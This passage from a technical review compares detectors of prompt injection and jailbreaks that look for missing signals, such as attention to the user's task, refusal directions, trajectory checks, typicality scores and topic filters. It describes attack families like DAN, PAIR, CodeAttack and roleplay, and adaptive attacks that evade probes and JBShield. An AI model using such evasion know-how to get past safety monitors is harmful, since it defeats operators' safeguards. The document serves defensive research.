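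The intervention helps because a model can detect an attack and proceed anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk in its reasoning but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

The two signals look complementary, but how to combine them depends on their errors. Qin and colleagues can require both alarms because their presence probe caught practically every injection in their tests. Doing the same with PIShield and Attention Tracker on Qwen would be a mistake, since PIShield ranks many successful attacks no higher than harmless inputs. Blocking when either detector fires would catch more attacks but also produce most of the false alarms from both. It seems more sensible to block based on the attention signal and use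 the presence signal for logging, reminders or a slower check.

Gupta and Tembey did not test any combination. They also set no thresholds, so the AUROC of 0.949 does not show how many successful attacks Attention Tracker would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Long documents and agents

Hung and colleagues concluded that the length of the outside text has little effect on the focus score, which fell only slightly in their test as the text grew. Zou and colleagues got a very different result when they ran Attention Tracker at a fixed threshold on a small Qwen model. The detector flagged almost none of the harmless inputs in four collections of short texts, but it flagged 99% and 98% of them in two collections of long documents of up to 10,000 words.

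The value b from the first section falls from nearly 1 on short texts to about 0.01 on long ones. The detector caught every attack hidden in the long documents, but an alarm there multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.01. On the short texts, the same threshold missed between 53% and 100% of attacks. Zou and colleagues tried other thresholds and found none that kept both false positives and missed attacks low across all four short collections. Their own detector, PIShield, averaged 0.5% false positives and 1.4% missed attacks in the same tests.

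A separate threshold for each document length might fix some of this, but only if attacked documents still score lower than harmless ones of the same length. Kawasaki and Lee found that they often don't in agent settings. They ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo with five models, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the outside text. The average AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing, and individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83. On Llama 3 8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

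Attention Tracker did better on two other agent benchmarks, averaging 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks on an email assistant. It reached 0.97 on one of the short-prompt sets that Hung and colleagues used. Kawasaki and Lee had corrected a bug in the released code that could misplace the boundaries between instruction and data, so that bug does not explain the failure on AgentDojo.

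Using AgentDojo examples instead of synthetic sentences to select the heads raised the average to only 0.62. One reason may be that the selection rule keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls under attack. In the Qwen model that Kawasaki and Lee examined, focus rose under attack in 41.7% of heads on AgentDojo, so the rule discards them.

Their alternative, AttnDA, is a trained classifier that uses every head. Leaving out a small correction for stability, it gives each head the weight

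w_h = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (σ²_attack + σ²_clean)

and adds up w_h × FS_h over all heads to get an alarm score, where FS_h is the focus score of head h alone. A head whose focus falls under attack gets a negative weight, so low focus there raises the alarm. A head whose focus rises gets a positive weight. Heads that separate the two groups cleanly count for more than noisy ones, whereas Attention Tracker counts every selected head equally.

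When Kawasaki and Lee trained and tested on AgentDojo, AttnDA averaged 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.62. When they trained AttnDA on any of the other three benchmarks, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo. Most of the gain therefore came from training on labelled examples from the same setting, which an absence-based detector is supposed to work without. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, and the 95% interval for the 0.94 average runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

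These poor results don't necessarily contradict the strong ones on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey tested larger and newer models on single prompts with a clearly marked boundary between task and data, while the AgentDojo inputs contained long, structured tool results. Kawasaki and Lee also did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. If their models resisted most of the injections, that would partly explain the weak overall score, because the detector scored only 0.691 and 0.636 on failed attacks. Splitting the agent results by outcome would show how much of the problem is due to input length and how much to the mix of successful and failed attacks.

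### Attackers who can see the score

In the five-signal comparison, Gupta and Tembey strengthened the attacks using only the target model's behaviour, without any detector's scores. The 0.949 was therefore measured against attackers who were trying to control the model but did not try to keep its attention on the user's task.

Qin and colleagues gave attackers access to the scores of their two attention probes in a small test on one model and one task. When an automated search aimed to evade the success probe, the system blocked 73% of working attacks, down from 94%. The share of all attacks that worked and got through rose from 0.6% to 24%. Three other searches got no working attacks past the system. Attention Tracker may be easier to evade, since it averages a few attention heads and an attacker with the same open model can identify them.

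## A missing refusal signal inside the model

A jailbreak has to get around the model's training to refuse, so the beginnings of a refusal may be missing inside the model. Harmless prompts lack them too, so a detector that checks for their absence also needs some other sign that the model should have been about to refuse. A drop in attention to the user's instruction, by contrast, can be a warning by itself, because harmless inputs normally keep the model's attention there.

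### Finding directions for harm and refusal

One can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each activation. Researchers look for a direction in that space along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. The standard method, difference of means, subtracts the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones and scales the result to length 1:

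v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measure how strongly a prompt activates a direction by its cosine similarity:

p = (h · v) / |h|

Here h is the prompt's hidden state, and h · v multiplies the matching numbers in h and v and adds the results. The score is 1 if h points along v, 0 if it has no component in that direction, and negative if it points the other way. For example, suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Scaling the difference, (2, 0), to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). A prompt at (2.4, 1.8) scores 0.8, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6.

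The same formula gives both directions, depending on where in the prompt one reads the hidden state. Chat software adds formatting tokens after the user's words to mark where the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the last formatting token. Chua and colleagues do much the same, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

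Models usually refuse plainly harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so these averages can't show whether the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the model mistakenly answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. They found that the answered harmful prompts were close to the refused harmful ones at the last instruction token, but close to the answered harmless ones at the last formatting token. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

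In a further test, the researchers asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the hidden states of a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In the comments on a forum post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mainly make the model produce refusal words. A missing refusal signal may therefore mean only that the model isn't about to produce such words.

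Studies from 2024 separated the two signals less clearly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 jailbreak types with 352 harmful prompts on four models. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked. They read that signal at the end-of-instruction tag, which other researchers had just linked to refusal, so they repeated the analysis with an average over all tokens. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, found that seven jailbreak methods moved prompts towards the region of safe ones on five models and also weakened the components that produce refusals.

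### Why a missing refusal needs a second signal

Few harmless prompts activate the refusal direction, so the value b from the first section is close to zero. If b is 1%, a missing refusal signal can multiply the odds that a prompt is an attack by at most 1.01.

A missing refusal signal can even be very slight evidence that a prompt is harmless. If 99% of harmless prompts and 90% of jailbreaks lack the signal, its absence multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

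A detector can also use the harmfulness signal, raising an alarm when that signal is present but the refusal signal is absent. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts activate the harmfulness signal, half of them without the refusal signal, and 60% of jailbreaks activate the first without the second. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. With one jailbreak per 1,000 prompts, about 5.7% of alarms would be for actual jailbreaks.

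Much of that strength comes from the harmfulness signal. If 70% of jailbreaks activate it, it alone multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.02 = 35. The missing refusal signal helps identify the harmful requests that the model seems likely to answer. An operator who is content to let the model refuse the others doesn't need to act on them.

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state lies closer to harmful or harmless examples. This makes it presence-based, and it doesn't use refusal. On the Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained as a safety filter. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the model's harmfulness signal, so Latent Guard may still work after that training removes the refusals.

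### Three jailbreak families

Chua and colleagues measured both signals on successful jailbreaks from three families. DAN prompts give the model a persona, PAIR uses another language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as computer code. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in a late layer, where the two directions are nearly independent. The last column shows the result of applying the rule "harm present, refusal absent".

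| Prompts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Would the rule flag them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Absent | Absent | No |
| Plainly harmful | Present | Present | No, but the model normally refuses |
| DAN (persona) | Present | Suppressed | Yes |
| PAIR (rewording) | Suppressed, below zero | Present | No |
| CodeAttack (code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | No |

The rule catches one of the three attack families. Treating any mismatch between the signals as suspicious could extend it to PAIR prompts, which combine weak harmfulness with strong refusal. But harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses show the same pattern, so the detector would add a security alarm to an unjustified refusal. Changing the rule would not help much with CodeAttack, because its prompts lie close to harmless ones on both signals.

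The PAIR result also weakens the case for using the refusal direction to predict whether a model will refuse. On Llama, the PAIR prompts activated the direction, and the model answered them anyway. This conflicts with one of the findings Chua and colleagues list, that successful attacks suppress the direction while the model reads the prompt.

The pattern changes on Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts both score moderate to high on both signals, with DAN closer to plainly harmful prompts. The rule might well miss all three families on this model. The comparison also shows only where groups of prompts lie, and does not set a threshold or count how many individual prompts a detector would catch.

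The harmfulness signal returns once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues extracted a new pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts scored about as high on both as other harmful replies, while replies to CodeAttack scored lower but were still distinct from harmless ones. A detector that reads the start of the reply could therefore catch attacks that look harmless at the prompt stage. But it would mostly rely on the presence of harm, because the refusal signal also returns for DAN and PAIR.

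HARC is a training method that links the two directions so that harmful inputs activate both. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43% to 9.2%. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%, probably because its prompts produced so little harmfulness signal to link to refusal. The training moved DAN and PAIR prompts into the region of plainly harmful ones, which should make the model safer but would also leave the "harm present, refusal absent" rule with less to detect. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the training.

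### Refusal features in successful and failed jailbreaks

A refusal direction is an average over many prompts and may mix several concepts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for more specific features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, each ideally standing for one concept. For each layer, the researchers took the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how much each one contributed to refusals and kept the 20 most important across the model.

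They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. They classified features that appeared in every category as refusal features (7 on Gemma and 10 on Llama) and features specific to some categories as harm features. When they forced the harm features to negative values, the refusal features fell by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Doing the same to random sets of features, each 100 times larger, reduced them by only 5% and 19%. This supports treating the harm features as a cause of refusal inside the model, and therefore expecting a refusal signal when they are active.

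To see what jailbreaks change, Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite disguised harmful prompts from a public dataset so that they were openly harmful again. Gemma refused 38% of the rewritten prompts and Llama 42%, and the comparison covers only the prompts that were refused. The table shows how much less the features activated on the disguised versions than on the open ones.

| Drop in activation | Gemma, successful jailbreaks | Gemma, failed | Llama, successful jailbreaks | Llama, failed |
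|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

On both models, the refusal features fell about four times as far in successful jailbreaks as in failed ones. On Llama, the harm features barely changed, as the rule requires. On Gemma, they fell by half, so a detector that requires a strong harmfulness signal would have a weaker one to use.

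Another experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows that refusal features are misleading by themselves. They trained a probe on the refusal features of plainly harmful and harmless prompts, then ran it on disguised prompts that had jailbroken the model. The probe classified 85% of these prompts as harmless on Gemma and 66% on Llama. The researchers counted these results as correct because they were testing whether the probe tracked refusal, but a defender would count them as missed attacks.

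They also trained an ordinary probe on the model's full activations. It classified 97% of Llama's successful jailbreaks as harmful, while the refusal probe detected no refusal in 66%. At least 63% must therefore meet both conditions, and a detector that flags prompts meeting both would have caught them. On Gemma, the ordinary probe classified 48% as harmful, and such a detector would have caught at least 33%. But this test contained only harmful prompts, so it gives no false-positive rate, and the ordinary probe on Llama may simply label almost any prompt harmful.

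### Roleplay and the start of the reply

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks that leave the harmful request in plain view and surround it with a persona, a scenario and instructions. They took harmful requests from two public test sets and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, with the same topic and format. They sent the requests to four models, both plainly and inside four roleplay templates. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests sent plainly, but 0% to 10.4% of those sent inside roleplay, averaged over the templates.

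To measure what happened inside, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless twins from that of the harmful requests. Call the result r for plain requests and d for requests inside roleplay. The share of the original difference that survives is

(d · r) / |r|²

A value near 1 means that roleplay leaves the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the original direction about the same size, and a value near 0 means that it removes almost all of that difference. In the late layers of three models on one test set, when roleplay got the model to answer, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at those later tokens.

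This is the DAN pattern from the table, and it appears in several models: the harm signal stays intact while the refusal signal weakens. The plain prompts included a standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could explain part of the change. But Gemma had no system message in either condition and gave similar values, 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the reply.

Turning these averages into a detector would be difficult. Even when the model refused, the difference before the reply was about 70% smaller than usual, so the gap between refusing and complying is small. The measurement also compares groups of harmful requests with their harmless twins, while a deployed detector receives a single prompt without a twin.

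Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the hidden states just before the reply. Adding back the lost difference restored refusal in up to 100% of cases in the best settings, although they tested these edits on the same requests they had used to design them. In a related experiment, edits that undid the scenario's effect raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma, so restoring the signal on every prompt would be a poor defence.

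*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a pattern which normally leads up to refusal often remains in earlier parts of the model after an attack has suppressed the final refusal signal. Its detector, SALO, looks for this pattern and improved detection of several attack families on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Like a harmfulness signal, the remaining pattern could show that a refusal should have followed.

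### JBShield and its rebuilt version

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, also combine two signals, but they replace the missing refusal with a positive sign of jailbreaking. Their "toxic concept" is the main direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. Their "jailbreak concept" is the main direction in which jailbreaks differ from plainly harmful prompts. For a new prompt with hidden state h, the detector calculates

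toxic score = cos(h − μ_harmless, v_toxic)

jailbreak score = cos(h − μ_harmful, v_jailbreak)

Each score uses the layer that best separates the relevant groups. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plainly harmful prompt should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so the detector leaves it for the model to refuse.

When Zhang and colleagues translated the jailbreak concept into the words it most resembles, they often got words such as "sure" and "yes". The concept may therefore capture much of the same change as a missing refusal. But the detector has to learn the concept from 30 examples of each type of attack, so it lacks the main advantage of an absence-based detector. With those examples, it averaged 95% accuracy against nine attacks on five models.

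Zhang and colleagues conclude that models still recognise harm inside jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues' results support this much more for DAN than for PAIR or CodeAttack. In Zhang and colleagues' own word lists for Mistral 7B, the toxic concept gave words such as "caution" and "warning" for several attacks, but "understood" and "received" for jailbreaks collected from social media. For those jailbreaks, the direction may reflect how the attack is written more than the harm in it.

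*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that an attacker who knows how the detector works has to suppress only one of the two signals, because the detector needs both. About half of the prompts adapted this way succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), checks whether the refusal signal follows a normal pattern through the model. It measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. Harmless and plainly harmful prompts each have a typical pattern. The jailbreaks adapted to JBShield matched neither, and their values were close to zero, between those of the other two groups.

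RTV learns the two patterns from 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, without any jailbreaks. For each pattern it calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a prompt lies from the average relative to the normal spread:

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the prompt's 15 numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. If there were only one number, with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a prompt at 0.16 would have a distance of 3. RTV measures the prompt's distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is unusually large. The expected signal is a resemblance to either group, so RTV treats a prompt that lacks it as suspicious.

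At a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, RTV caught all 164 jailbreaks adapted to JBShield. At 1% it caught 81%, although with only 200 ordinary test prompts, that rate depends on about two false alarms. Derya and Sunar also ran RTV on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks that Zhang and colleagues used. At the 5% setting, it caught every prompt from five attacks, 96% of the jailbreaks from social media, and 88% of prompts with an optimised string of text added. It caught 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves its wording automatically, and 58% from PAIR. JBShield, which had examples of each attack, reached 97% and 77% accuracy on those two.

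PAIR was also the family that the "harm present, refusal absent" rule missed while refusal was active. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's natural wording produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a PAIR attack, only about 1% of RTV's alarms at the 5% setting would be real.

Derya and Sunar also tested attackers with full knowledge of RTV. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this difficulty to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. That explanation is not entirely convincing, since harmless prompts lack a refusal signal too. The attack may instead be difficult because it has to match 15 related numbers at once. The attackers could only add text to a fixed request. An attacker who could reword the whole request might do much better, since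 42% of the PAIR prompts got past RTV without being designed to.

All of these tests used Llama 3 8B, and the harmless prompts came from one collection of general instructions. The attacks that RTV caught every time included requests translated into Zulu or written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. RTV may have flagged these because of their unusual format, regardless of what they asked for. The tests did not include harmless questions in Zulu, so RTV might flag those as well.

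## Requests unlike known safe ones: Trust The Typical and topic filters

A detector can also compare the text of a request with known safe requests, without using the model it protects. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, called T3, in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that attacks have to depart from ordinary language to work, so a detector that learns what safe requests look like needs no examples of attacks. Topic filters apply the idea more narrowly by checking whether each request matches the subject of one application, such as a bank's help desk.

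### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

T3's reference set holds about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions to AI assistants. Three encoders, which are small language models, convert every prompt into a vector, or list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that are close together.

For a new prompt, T3 calculates four measures with each encoder. To get precision and density, it draws a ball around each safe prompt that just reaches that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. Suppose there are m safe prompts, and the ball around safe prompt x_i has radius r_i. For a new prompt y,

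precision(y) = 1 if |y − x_i| ≤ r_i for at least one i, and 0 otherwise

density(y) = (number of balls that contain y) / (k × m)

Precision in this sense has nothing to do with the share of alarms that are real, which often goes by the same name.

Suppose safe prompts lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 on a line, with k = 1. The points from 1 to 4 each have a nearest neighbour at distance 1, so their balls have radius 1. The nearest neighbour of 9 is 4, so the ball around 9 has radius 5 and runs from 4 to 14.

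| New prompt at | Balls that contain it | Precision | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Those around 2 and 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 12 | The one around 9 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 20 | None | 0 | 0 |

The prompt at 12 lies in an empty stretch and counts as covered only because of one odd safe example. Yet its density is 0.2, which looks average. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a prompt from the same population as the reference set has an expected density of 1/m, also 0.2 here. Using more neighbours helps. With k = 2, the density at 12 falls to 0.1, half the average. But the ball around 9 also grows, to run from 3 to 15.

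T3's real reference set may contain some odd examples. An appendix lists hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, as one of its sources. Ganguly and colleagues note elsewhere that the "safe" replies in that collection include lists of profanities.

To compute recall and coverage, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts under test. Recall is the share of safe reference prompts that fall inside this ball. Coverage is 1 if at least one falls inside and 0 otherwise.

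T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, giving 12 numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, it splits the reference set in half and measures the prompts in one half against the other. It then fits a one-class model, trained only on safe examples. One version fits a mixture of bell curves to the safe values, and another draws a boundary around them. A prompt gets a high alarm score if its 12 numbers fit the safe pattern poorly.

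### Strong on insults, weak on polite requests

The table gives the FPR@95 range for the two versions of T3, next to the lowest value for any presence-based model in the same comparison. Perspective API is Google's service for scoring toxic comments, and PolyGuard is a safety filter like Llama Guard.

| Test set | Harmful content | T3, AUROC | T3, FPR@95 | Best presence-based FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
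| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | Toxic online comments | 0.925–0.968 | 17.2–20.8% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | Blunt harmful instructions | 0.958–0.968 | 15.8–17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.759–0.862 | 45.4–53.6% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.758–0.810 | 58.5–67.0% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
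| XSTest | Harmful questions worded much like harmless ones | 0.580–0.679 | 81.4–87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3 is far ahead of its competitors on OffensEval and AdvBench but behind on HarmBench and XSTest. On XSTest its AUROC is not much better than guessing, while DuoGuard, another trained safety model, reached 0.84. Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement on the best competitor, but they compare T3 with DuoGuard's 75.2% rather than with Perspective API, which did better on OffensEval. Against Perspective API, the improvement is about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on a set of hateful tweets.

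The percentages also seem to measure missed attacks instead of false alarms. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts, but their reported figures only match shares of the harmful prompts. In a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, T3's reported FPR@95 was 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but doesn't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another test, with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported 4.35% is 2 of the 46 attacks.

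The figures are therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector lets 95% of safe prompts pass. Lower is still better, so the ranking of the detectors stands. But the claimed reduction of up to 40 times with T3 would apply to missed attacks, not false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, T3 would catch about 98% of the harmful prompts in OffensEval, 83% to 84% in AdvBench and only 33% to 42% in HarmBench. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of T3's alarms would be real if the harmful prompts were like OffensEval's, and less than 1% if they were like HarmBench's.

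Toxic language is easier to detect than a politely worded harmful request. Slurs and insults rarely appear in instructions to an AI assistant, so an encoder is likely to place them far from the reference set. A polite harmful request is usually a short, clear question or instruction, like most of the reference set, and may concern a topic the set also covers, such as chemistry or computers. It is harmful because of what someone could do with the answer, and that may barely affect its vector.

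Results from a simpler detector in the same paper, which uses only the distance from a prompt to its nearest safe neighbours, support this explanation. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84 on the six toxicity sets, but below 0.5 on four of the six sets of attacks and harmful requests. On BeaverTails, one of those four, it was 0.22, so the harmful prompts were usually closer to the reference set than new safe prompts were. These requests did not have to depart from ordinary language, contrary to the argument behind T3.

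### Differences in source and style

In most of these tests, the harmful and safe prompts come from different sources. OffensEval supplies offensive tweets, while the safe prompts are mostly instructions to assistants. A detector could do very well by telling tweets from instructions, without detecting whether the tweets are offensive. Testing it on harmless tweets would reveal this, but the safe prompts include none.

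*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) suggests how much such differences can help. One detector in the paper compares the probability that a language model assigns to a text before and after training on texts about the permitted subject. Its AUROC was above 0.99 when the unwanted texts came from different datasets, and so differed in both topic and style. The AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.82 when the detector had to separate one news topic from others in the same dataset, but it stayed at or above 0.95 on two sets of short requests to digital assistants.

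T3 was also tested on safe and harmful examples from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in hh-rlhf as safe examples and the rejected replies as harmful ones. Every method, including T3, scored about 0.5. They reasonably blame the profanity in the "safe" replies and the near-identical wording of many pairs. These problems also make the test unusually hard, so it can't show how much of the OffensEval score comes from style.

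OR-Bench is more informative because it contains both toxic prompts and safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on it, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.93. But for this test Ganguly and colleagues built the reference set from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. If an operator built it from ordinary instructions instead, T3 might flag many of the safe prompts that look alarming.

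The same problem affects a test on HILL, a jailbreak method that rephrases harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 caught 44 of 46 such prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, with Dolly, a general collection of instructions, as its only source of safe prompts. The test contained no set of real students' questions in the same style, so T3 may have flagged the prompts for their style alone.

Some detectors seem to depend less on the source of their training data. *SelfGuard* (2026), which covers attacks that combine images and text, is trained on one harmless dataset, and its AUROC fell only from 0.977 to 0.972 when the harmless test samples came from a different dataset. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) states that its training and test prompts share a source, and reports a modest drop on 412 test prompts that overlap little with the training prompts. Attack collections can also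 be narrow. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which retests a different detector on unseen datasets, notes that one released set of attacks repeats the same request with different endings.

### The other prompts in the batch

Recall and coverage probably also raise T3's scores because they depend on the other new prompts. A benchmark can contain hundreds of similar attacks, so an attack's nearest neighbours are often other attacks. The ball around the attack is then small, and few or no safe prompts fall inside it. In real traffic, nearly all the neighbours would be harmless.

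In the earlier example, the safe points are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and k = 1. If a strange new prompt is at 20 and the other new prompts are attacks at 19 and 21, the ball around 20 runs from 19 to 21, and recall is 0. If the others are harmless prompts at 1.5 and 3.5, the ball extends down to 3.5 and contains the safe points at 4 and 9, so recall is 2/5. An ordinary prompt at 2.5, with the same two harmless prompts, also has a recall of 2/5.

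In general, recall and coverage provide no information about a single attack among harmless prompts. Suppose all but one of n new prompts come from the same population as the reference set. Wherever the remaining prompt lies, a safe reference prompt is as likely to be close to it as any other new prompt is. The remaining prompt's expected recall is therefore k/n, whether it is ordinary or bizarre.

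On four test sets, Ganguly and colleagues reported an FPR@95 of 0.1% to 3.9% using only recall and coverage, and 21% to 35% using only precision and density. The second range is probably closer to what an operator would see, since precision and density don't depend on the rest of the traffic. Comparing each new prompt with a stored batch of attacks would make recall and coverage informative again, but it would also make T3 a partly presence-based detector.

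T3's scores also depend heavily on the encoders. When Ganguly and colleagues ran the comparison with a larger, four-billion-parameter encoder, T3's reported FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 31% and 41%.

### Filters for an application's subject

A request has low topical coverage if it shares little subject matter with an application's declared purpose or with the requests it normally receives. Low coverage is much more informative for a narrow application than for a general chatbot. For example, a question about explosives has no obvious place in a clinic's booking assistant, whereas a general chatbot receives questions on countless subjects.

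*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes an early filter of this kind from GovTech, Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The filter reads the developer's system prompt, which states what the application is for, and the user's request, then estimates the probability that the request is off topic. A new application has no real user requests to train on, so the team had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them on topic, and trained the filter on some of the pairs.

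On 17,201 such pairs, the better of two versions of the trained filter caught 99% of off-topic requests, and 99% of its alarms were correct. Measuring the similarity between the two texts in each pair caught only 42%. One reason may be that a relevant question often looks nothing like a description of the application, which makes it hard to set a similarity threshold. The trained filter needed labelled examples of off-topic requests, but not of attacks.

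The team also paired harmful prompts from public test sets with random system prompts. The two versions flagged 83% and 99% of the HarmBench prompts. But random pairing makes nearly every harmful request off topic, so these rates are weak evidence of how well either version would catch attackers who choose an application whose topic fits their request.

It is harder to explain why one version separated JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.92. Random pairing should put both groups off topic, so a perfect topic filter would flag both. This version must have reacted to something other than the topic, perhaps the wording.

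GovTech has used the filter internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua, Chan and Khoo acknowledge that "off-topic" loses its meaning when an application may discuss anything, so the method does not suit general-purpose chatbots.

A newer filter by Shaheen and Mendelson needs no off-topic examples. It records which internal features of a language model are most active in each layer and, on permitted texts, counts how often one feature follows another from one layer to the next. It then flags texts with unfamiliar sequences of features. On news topics its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.98, better than the detector that compares probabilities. But on CLINC150, whose permitted requests cover 150 narrow tasks, it scored only 0.74 with a small model and 0.84 with a larger one, apparently because the features were too coarse to separate those tasks from everything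 else.

Some of the filter's mistakes on news were reasonable. After learning from business articles, it accepted technology articles about company earnings, which arguably belong to both subjects.

### Harmless but off topic, harmful but on topic

Even a perfect topic filter would make two kinds of mistake as an attack detector, because a request can be off topic without being harmful, or harmful without being off topic. If a bank used one to protect its assistant, the filter would flag harmless requests unrelated to banking and miss harmful requests about banking.

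| Request to the bank's assistant | Topic filter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When does the branch open? | Passes | Correct |
| How long should I boil lentils? | Flagged | False alarm |
| A request for help with a weapon | Flagged | Correct |
| A request for help with hiding stolen money | Passes | Missed attack |

The lentil question is a false alarm only if the filter is meant to detect attacks. The bank may still want to refuse it, to save money or to avoid giving advice outside its business. But it should not treat the user as an attacker, since people with harmless off-topic questions may well outnumber attackers.

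Strict filters also often refuse valid questions that contain an out-of-scope word, as *Carolina Guide* (2026) notes. The paper describes a university assistant for questions about academic policy. When its filter rejects a question, the assistant searches for related permitted material and suggests another wording, which makes a mistaken refusal less of a problem for the user.

The boundary between on-topic and off-topic requests is often unclear. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) sorts off-topic requests into four levels. The hardest are in the assistant's domain and on a related topic, but ask for something outside its duties. A filter that checks only the subject of a request would tend to let these through.

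An attacker can also make an off-topic request look on topic. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as their own topic filters, giving them the system prompts of 21 single-purpose assistants with instructions to refuse anything else. The off-topic requests were exam questions, sent first in plain form and then inside text that resembled the assistant's usual business, which is a form of padding. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 71% of the disguised ones.

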